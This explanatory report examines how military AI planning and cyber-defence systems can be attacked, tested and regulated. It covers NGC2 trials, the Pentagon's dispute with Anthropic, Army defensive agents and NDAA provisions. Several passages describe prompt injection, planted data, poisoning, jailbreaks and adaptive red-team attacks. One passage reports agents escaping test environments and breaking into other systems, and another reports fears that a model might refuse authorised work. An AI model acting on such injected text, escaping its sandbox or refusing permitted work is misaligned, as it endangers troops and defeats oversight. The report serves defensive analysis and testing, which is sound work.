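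Such a record shows what an agent read, not what changed its answer, so a few of the 14 would probably have come out the same without the compromise. Including them wastes some time but does no other harm. It's more dangerous when information travels outside the records. An officer might read a false summary at 21:00 and repeat it at the midnight briefing, and no software would connect the two.

The staff also don't know at 03:00 that the intrusion began at 20:00. Until they find out, they have to treat as suspect every recommendation made since the last time they know the application was sound. If that was a check at noon, the number of suspect recommendations roughly doubles.

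### Quarantine and whiteboards at Fort Irwin

The Army's July 2026 trial of NGC2 in the California desert shows that a division can do part of this. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* describes a ten-day event with about 10,000 participants, including forces from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The 4th Infantry Division used the platform against a dedicated opposing force across a training area of 1,000 square miles, according to Axios.

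During recent NGC2 testing, a suspicious application was automatically detected and quarantined. Axios does not report how long the quarantine took, or whether anyone traced and withdrew the recommendations that had used the application. On a platform where more than 40 applications share data, tracing those recommendations is probably harder than quarantining the application.

Connection faults temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. The U.S. Army says NGC2 can use private 5G, satellite and ground links, which should make such losses rarer. If each kind of link worked 90% of the time and they failed independently, all three would be down at once only 0.1% of the time. But failures may not be independent, because desert heat or an artillery shell can affect all the radios in a vehicle at once.

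Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps while learning to use their tablets. These were an accidental but good fallback, because a whiteboard needs no connection or software. The published accounts of the trial do not include a comparison of units fighting with tablets and units fighting with whiteboards, which would have been valuable. The division still has time to run one. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" and plans to spend a year refining how the division fights with it, according to Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

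### Local models, fixed rules and paper

A headquarters that loses its best tools can step down through several ways of working, and each needs its own training.

| Mode | What the staff still have | What it depends on | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI | Large models and agents, with data from the whole corps | Links, the data layer and the supplier | Questioning recommendations |
| Local model | A smaller model on the headquarters' own computers | Power, and local data that grows old | Learning its particular mistakes |
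| Fixed rules | Calculations of distance, fuel and travel time | Correct figures, typed in by hand | Knowing what the rules leave out |
| Manual work | Paper maps, voice radio and staff planning | People and time | Regular practice |

This order of fallback modes works when the connection is lost, but it can mislead a headquarters whose data an enemy has corrupted. A fallback mode helps only if it doesn't rely on the component that failed. If the enemy has planted a false track in the common data layer, the local model and the route calculator will both use it, and so will an officer who copies her paper map from the screen. The staff would have to skip these modes and rely on voice reports from people who can see the ground. If the enemy has manipulated only the planning agent, the fixed rules may be enough.

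Switching to manual work also takes preparation. If a brigade prints its map every hour, its staff can start from a picture at most an hour old instead of from nothing. The staff should agree beforehand on a trigger for switching, such as 15 minutes without a link, because people tend to keep hoping that the screen will come back.

Manual planning is the skill staff are most likely to have lost when they need it. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier studies of unused skills and found that people lose more the longer they go without practice, and that mental tasks suffer more than physical ones. Manual planning, such as choosing a river crossing from a map, is mostly mental. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to find their position from the stars. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyber attacks.

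Staff turnover would erode the ability to plan by hand even if nobody forgot how. If a third of the officers leave each year and nobody teaches their replacements the skill, only about 30% of the staff will ever have learned it after three years. Practicing one night a month without the AI would help. The exercise should come with little warning, because staff who know when the system will be shut off will print everything beforehand.

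### Availability when the enemy chooses the moment

Engineers measure how often a system is usable with a simple formula:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

MTBF (mean time between failures) is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and MTTR (mean time to repair) is how long it takes on average to repair. If the planning system runs for 200 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair, A is 200/202, or about 99%, and the system is down for about 87 hours a year. With a second, independent system of the same availability, both would be down together for less than an hour a year.

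The formula works for parts that wear out, because they fail more or less at random and past failures are a guide to future ones. The chance that an ordinary fault has the system down when the captain must choose a crossing is about 1%, but an enemy who can cause a two-hour outage will wait until then to cause it.

Repair doesn't end an attack the way it ends a fault, either. Ross and colleagues describe an adversary who keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defenders' efforts. If the enemy comes back through the same flaw half an hour after each two-hour repair, the system runs for only half an hour in every two and a half hours, and availability falls to 20%. The second system may not help, because a flaw they share will bring down both at once.

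The formula also counts a running system as available even when its output is false. The document application ran without interruption from 20:00 to 03:00, so those seven hours would raise its availability score. To get a useful figure, a headquarters should count them as an outage, but it can do so only after finding out when the compromise began.

### Losing a supplier

A headquarters can also lose its AI when no software has failed and no enemy has attacked. In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Claude from its systems after a dispute with the model's developer, Anthropic. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

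The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that no US company had publicly received that label before. An order dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The order allowed exceptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

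The department's argument is about dependence. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, says Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic calls the inquiry routine. Michael said on a podcast that the inquiry made him wonder what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left troops at risk. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael also feared a rogue developer could poison the model. In court, the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations.

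Anthropic says the government punished it for its views on AI safety, which would violate its right to free speech, and gave it no chance to dispute the label. It also argues that the government interpreted a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any contractor.

The courts have split, partly because the department used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in that case requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the judge found this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

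In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington instead upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; Associated Press, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode). The AP story quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects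 the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control of training and its theoretical ability to send updates. A copy of a model on a closed network should therefore keep running if its supplier withdraws, at least until it needs an update, but it will keep any restrictions from its training.

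Replacing Claude took longer than installing another model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and any replacement needed security approval. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that the Maven Smart System contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's code. Parameter, a weaker source that relays Reuters' reporting, says some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel, and quotes a contractor's estimate that approving replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months.

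The department moved faster than that. It signed agreements with seven other companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and nine days later the move off Anthropic was still under way (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the autumn a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

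If a force lost its only supplier once in five years and needed six months to replace it, the availability formula would give 60/66, or about 91%, far worse than the 99% from ordinary faults. The department avoided most of an interruption like that because it kept using Claude during the changeover, including in the war with Iran. If a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew overnight, there might be no such overlap.

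Michael's own remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". Whoever wins in court, a second supplier helps if the first one refuses, fails or is banned. It helps less against mistakes that the models share, and staff also have to know the second model. Lauren Kahn, who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments on automation bias, told Scientific American that she worries about the early period after a switch, when people check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. A brigade could reduce that risk by using its second model one day a week.

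### Agents that defend the network

People may be too slow to isolate a compromised component when the attacker is software. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's part of the US military network, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for cyber work. The task force began with a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said in October that a person still checked all the agents' work and that the command would gradually give the agents more freedom.

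Project Griffin, a separate Army programme, is meant to let agents act against an intruder within limits that a human operator sets. The planned system would decide centrally on defensive actions across the Army's network. The Vanguard USA reports that companies sent 108 proposals in the week the competition was open and that the Army chose two. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked what else could respond to thousands of automated attacks. He said the Army's existing monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would miss about 100 of every 1,000 attacks. He gave no false-alarm rate, which matters more once software acts on the alarms by itself.

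The Army also plans decoys that would draw attackers away from its most valuable systems and waste computing time that the attackers usually have to pay for to run their AI agents. Decoys can produce unusually reliable alarms because genuine users have no reason to open them. If a network has 10 real databases and 30 decoys that look the same, an intruder who picks at random has a 75% chance of opening a decoy first. An intruder who opens two different databases has about a 94% chance of opening at least one decoy. Those odds fall sharply if the intruder has stolen an account and can see which databases its owner uses.

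Decoys are dangerous in a command network because they are false data that the army has planted in its own systems. If the brigade's planning agent read from a decoy track database, it might put nonexistent tanks on the map. The network would have to keep its own agents out of the decoys without leaving any sign that an intruder could use to identify them.

A defensive agent with wide powers is also an attractive target. An intruder who takes over an agent that can isolate any application does not need to break the other 40 applications. The intruder may not need to take over the agent either, because attackers write many of the logs, file names and messages it reads. A prompt injection in a file name could make the agent cut off the data layer during a battle.

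Eubank said that none of the command's agents had "strayed to this point", and credited the tight limits on what they may do. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the agents have been running only since April, partly in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

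Limiting what a defensive agent can do can reduce the damage when its judgement fails. The Army could let the agent isolate two applications an hour on its own, require a person's approval for a third, and never let it disconnect the data layer or edit its own rules. A deceived agent could then isolate only 5% of a 40-application platform in the first hour without approval. The same limit would hold back a sound agent facing an attack that spreads to ten applications in a minute, so the Army has to decide whether it is more worried about a deceived agent or a fast-spreading attack. Eubank said the open question is whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act.

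## How the defences are tested and what US law requires

Before the Army can sensibly decide how much freedom to give a defensive agent, it needs to know how the agent performs against someone trying to deceive it. It needs to know the same about the filters, cross-checks and access controls around the brigade's planning agent. An inspector can confirm that each of these is running and up to date, but the commander needs to know whether they make wrong recommendations rarer or less harmful when a skilled attacker is trying to cause them.

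### Counting wrong recommendations

Suppose staff officers plan 400 simulated river crossings, half with a new defence and half without it, and an attacker interferes in half of each group. The table shows invented results.

| Wrong recommendations out of 100 | No attacker | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 5 | 30 |
| With the defence | 8 | 12 |

The defence prevents 18 wrong recommendations in every 100 during attacks but adds three in every 100 when there is no attack, perhaps because a filter discards genuine reports. If all mistakes did equal harm, the defence would be worth having only if the enemy attacked more than one recommendation in seven. Testers would miss the added mistakes if they skipped the attack-free runs, and without undefended runs they might credit the defence with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

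The testers should also measure harm, for example by counting the vehicles that set off for the wrong crossing and timing how long the staff take to notice. A defence that helps the staff recall the lead battalion within ten minutes is valuable even if the false ranking still reaches the captain's screen.

A few good results are weak evidence that a defence works. If an attacker fails in all ten test river crossings, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the attacker fails in all 100, the upper limit is about 3%. A brigade cannot cross a river 100 times for a test, so most of the runs have to be simulations, with a few field exercises to check that the simulations are realistic.

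### Checklists and purple teams

A compliance checklist is the cheapest kind of assessment, and the only kind that can easily cover every network a large force owns. The US zero trust programme, with its 91 target-level activities, relies heavily on one. A checklist can expose obvious gaps, such as a missing list of approved agents, but it can't show whether a control works in practice. In a 2018 review of weapon systems, GAO described a test in which intrusion detection software identified the attackers, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

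The department also uses purple-team assessments, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together with the system's owners. MeriTalk reports that these assessments examine how simulated adversaries and defensive cyber forces interact within an IT environment. They therefore measure how far an intruder gets and who notices. For example, the red team might try to reach the track database with a stolen login while the defenders watch for an alert. If none appears, the teams can fix the detection rule and repeat the attack the same afternoon.

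The defenders in a purple-team exercise know that a test is under way, so the exercise can't show how two tired captains would react to a real alarm. It may also cover the network but leave out the AI's recommendations. For example, a team could prove that the document application can't write to the track database without testing whether a paragraph planted in a document can make the AI rank the ford first.

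The AI tools that the department asked companies about could find likely attack paths, simulate attacks and analyse how well the alerts work, which might allow many more assessments. But if the software draws on a fixed library of attacks, its results will mostly show how well a network resists those attacks.

### AI red teams, GARD and SABER

An AI red team attacks the model or agent itself. For a recognition model, it might measure the share of tanks that the model misses, and for an agent, the share of planted instructions that the agent follows. The team can run thousands of attacks, so its figures can be precise. But a test of the model alone leaves out the cameras, the other sensors and the officer. This can greatly affect the results, as it did with the RAND patches, which worked far better on digital images than in the field.

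DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Many defences at the time worked only against the attack they were designed for, and GARD's researchers looked for more general ones. The programme has ended, and its testing tools are probably its most lasting products. Armory is software that runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in ordinary surroundings. These tools made comparisons between defences fairer, but they are mainly for recognition models and predate today's planning agents.

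DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build an AI red team that the rest of the Defense Department could copy. Its members are meant to combine attacks on AI with hacking, electronic warfare and physical tricks, and to try them on autonomous ground and air vehicles in operational exercises. This is much closer to what an enemy would do. DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates. Results for uncrewed vehicles would be only indirect evidence about a planning agent, whose main weakness is the text it reads.

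### Field exercises and the shrinking test office

A field exercise can test the whole recommendation chain, including the radios, the officers and the effects of fatigue. Such tests can reveal a lot. According to GAO's 2018 review, testers between 2012 and 2017 found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another case, a programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

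Those teams usually had days or weeks, while a hostile state may prepare for years. Exercises also place limits on the attackers that a real enemy would not face. Testers need permission to jam GPS because the jamming can affect civil aircraft, and a general who has brought thousands of soldiers to the desert may not want a red team to shut down the network on the first day. Exercises also produce only a few decisions to examine, so it is hard to tell whether a defence worked or the defenders were lucky.

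The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons tests and reports on them to Congress, has shrunk since May 2025. Hegseth ordered it cut that month to 46 people, about half its earlier staff, saying it duplicated other work. The office does not seem to have published a measurement of how often an attacker can change an NGC2 recommendation. Congress has protected some testers by requiring the defence secretary to give it a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

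The best-known comparable event outside the United States is Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia runs every year. National teams defend a fictional country's networks against a live red team. Because the teams face the same attacks, the organisers can compare them, which is rarely possible in a field exercise. The scores reflect how well each team defends its networks and keeps services running, not whether a commander received a wrong recommendation. Britain's defence ministry published a policy on dependable AI in 2024, but no state seems to have published results of attacks on an AI system that recommends military plans.

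### Attackers who adapt

All these methods overstate protection if the testers use a fixed set of attacks. Developers fix the failures those attacks expose, so the score rises, but an enemy can study the defence, change one detail of an attack and try again.

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the attacks in a test set but only half of new ones. An enemy who tries five new attacks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, has a 97% chance that at least one works. In October 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and universities examined published defences and reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt can defeat most of them, including many that had seemed almost perfect.

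A better test gives the red team the defence's design, plenty of time and many attempts, and reports how the red team's success grows with effort, for instance after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The red team should also be free to change its goal. A test that counts only forbidden tool calls would miss an attacker who switches from planting instructions to planting false data, which Choi and colleagues found very effective.

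Adaptive tests are harder to compare, because a weak red team makes any defence look strong. Testers could check for this by giving the team a second system with a known weakness. If the team can't break into that one, its failure against the new defence is little evidence that the defence works.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress has told the US Department of Defense to secure its AI, but not to run this kind of test. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. President Trump signed the version for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, gives the defence secretary 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address seven threats:

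- model serialization attacks, which hide program code in a model file
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, for example by asking it many questions
- jailbreaks, which use cleverly worded requests to get around a model's restrictions
- supply chain attacks.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Separately, the secretary must review how well the department's current practices work and report any gaps to the two Armed Services committees. The report must also cover the risks from unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern.

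Section 1513 deals mainly with suppliers. It requires a security framework covering insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. In *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects these rules to influence security standards well beyond defence because the department buys so much.

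Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 names false GPS signals, decoys or lying informants. The seven threats in section 1512 are a minimum, so the department could add to them. Section 1513 mentions "adversarial tampering", which Crowell & Moring explain as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes. An inflatable tank can change the AI's recommendation without compromising any of these. A contractor could therefore meet every requirement based on the named threats and still leave the brigade vulnerable to decoys and lying informants.

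The framework also has to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's existing scheme for checking contractors' security. That saves contractors from learning a second system, but it could turn the framework into another checklist. The law does require measures of progress and effectiveness, and the department could use the rate of wrong recommendations under attack as one of them.

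The fiscal 2026 act sets these dates, including some from section 1533, which creates a team to assess the department's AI models:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Section 1512: AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1513: update to Congress on progress | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1512: report on current security and its gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1533: standard method for assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 |
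| Section 1533: assessment of major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

Neither the section 1512 policy nor the report appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell what the review found. The department may still have met the deadlines, since the report goes to the committees and section 1512 doesn't require publication. Section 1513 sets a deadline only for the progress update, not for the framework itself.

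Unlike sections 1512 and 1513, section 1509 of the same act carries a funding penalty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the section limits funds for the department's main effort to connect the services' command networks until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress.

If I Corps has NGC2 by the end of 2027, as Anduril expects, the whole corps could be using it before the department has to finish assessing its major systems under section 1533. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). NGC2 as a whole would easily qualify, but a specialised planning agent used by only a few headquarters might not, even if much depends on its advice.

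### The Tailoring Guide and the June memorandum

The department's 2025 AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which predates the new law, adapts the ordinary process for approving computer systems to cover AI. Under that process, staff choose security controls that suit a system, assess them, and keep monitoring the system after approval.

The guide now has more force in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. When the department's components develop proprietary software, they may use only AI tools that were built to the guide's requirements and have formal security approval. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models and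 versions they used, which would help them find the affected software if a coding model turns out to have a backdoor. These rules cover tools that write software, so they don't directly govern an agent that recommends a river crossing.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Agencies must test AI for security and reliability, and write contracts under which neither a company nor an adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system.

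Such a contract could protect the brigade from a poisoned update or a supplier that withdraws its model. It could also delay an urgent security fix if the supplier has to wait for government approval. It would not stop an enemy from deceiving the planning agent with a false report, because doing so does not involve disabling or changing anything.

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes plans for an AI test range and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, but gives no deadline for either. Agencies had 120 days to review their purchasing processes so they could bring in advanced models quickly, and the bodies that set rules for national security systems had 90 days to issue policies on AI use. The test range could be the most useful result for command networks if red teams can attack whole recommendation chains there, not just models.

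### Reporting AI incidents

Even good tests miss some failures, so the department also needs to learn from those that happen in use. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The text is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. An incident would be an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

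1. causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
2. operates outside its approved limits
3. seriously degrades a mission's performance or reliability
4. behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The fourth category covers near misses, which reveal a weakness before anyone dies. If the captain discovered the false ranking before any vehicles moved, she could report it. An official would decide whether the problem needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the secretary would have to require a correction plan and proof that any fixes were in place before operational use of the system continued. Soldiers and contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

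The programme would still miss attacks that nobody notices. If the brigade drove into an ambush at the ford, the staff might blame bad luck or a poor informant and never report the planning agent. A rise in reports could also mean either more attacks or soldiers reporting more honestly. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the programme the first of its kind but says many details remain vague.

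The programme is not yet law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In November, negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first step towards a vote on a large package that may include the defence bill. Talks were continuing, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the reporting programme.

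A separate Senate bill would put new reporting duties on large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have 72 hours to report any acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. This could help the brigade, because a supplier may discover a poisoned model long before any headquarters sees its effects.

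### Faster fielding or more testing first

The bluntest case for speed is in Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote as claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Supporters of this view can point out that people also die if delay forces soldiers to fight with slower and less accurate tools, and that developers change AI software so often that the version examined in a year-long test might no longer be in use when the test ends. Early use also exposes faults, as it did with the NGC2 prototype in 2025.

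The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require a very senior official to approve high-consequence AI in writing before operational use. The department would first have to complete realistic tests, including under "adversarial conditions where feasible", and prepare fallback procedures and logs. AI that recommends lethal targets would automatically count as high-consequence. The river-crossing agent might count only if the secretary decided that such systems carried a material risk of death or major mission failure.

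In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress similarly calls for strong safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act. ARI, another American advocacy group, says that section 1513 "closes a dangerous gap". At least one Army official shares part of this concern. In Lawrence's (2026) *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the official asks for help deploying defensive agents securely, because vulnerable ones would leave the Army more exposed.

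Advocates of testing also make a good case that early use can't be relied on to reveal the faults, because an enemy has every reason to save its best attack for a war. Years of smooth peacetime use would show that the system copes with ordinary errors but reveal little about how it copes with a serious attack, and by then the force might depend on it.

Section 1513 doesn't settle the argument. It tells the secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits of new requirements. A simple calculation shows what he would need to know. Suppose again that staff working by hand are wrong 20% of the time and the software is wrong 5% of the time when nobody attacks it. Let a be the share of recommendations that an enemy can corrupt without anyone noticing, and k the harm from such a corruption compared with an ordinary mistake. The software then does less harm than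 the staff if

0.05(1 − a) + ka < 0.20.

If a mistake planted by the enemy does as much harm as an ordinary one (k = 1), the software outperforms people until the enemy corrupts about 16% of its recommendations, which favours early fielding. If the enemy chooses the most damaging mistakes and each does ten times the harm (k = 10), the limit falls to about 1.5%. The calculation somewhat understates the software's advantage, since an enemy can deceive people too. But neither a checklist nor a speed trial can measure a, the share of recommendations the enemy corrupts, so someone has to attack the system to find out whether early fielding is justified.

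The Army doesn't have to hold back everything until then. While a red team attacks a copy of the planning agent, the Army could use the agent for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as routes for supply convoys behind the front. It would wait for the results before using the agent's rankings to send several hundred vehicles across a river. The red team would have to repeat its main attacks whenever the supplier changed the model, because an attack that failed against the old version might work against the new one.
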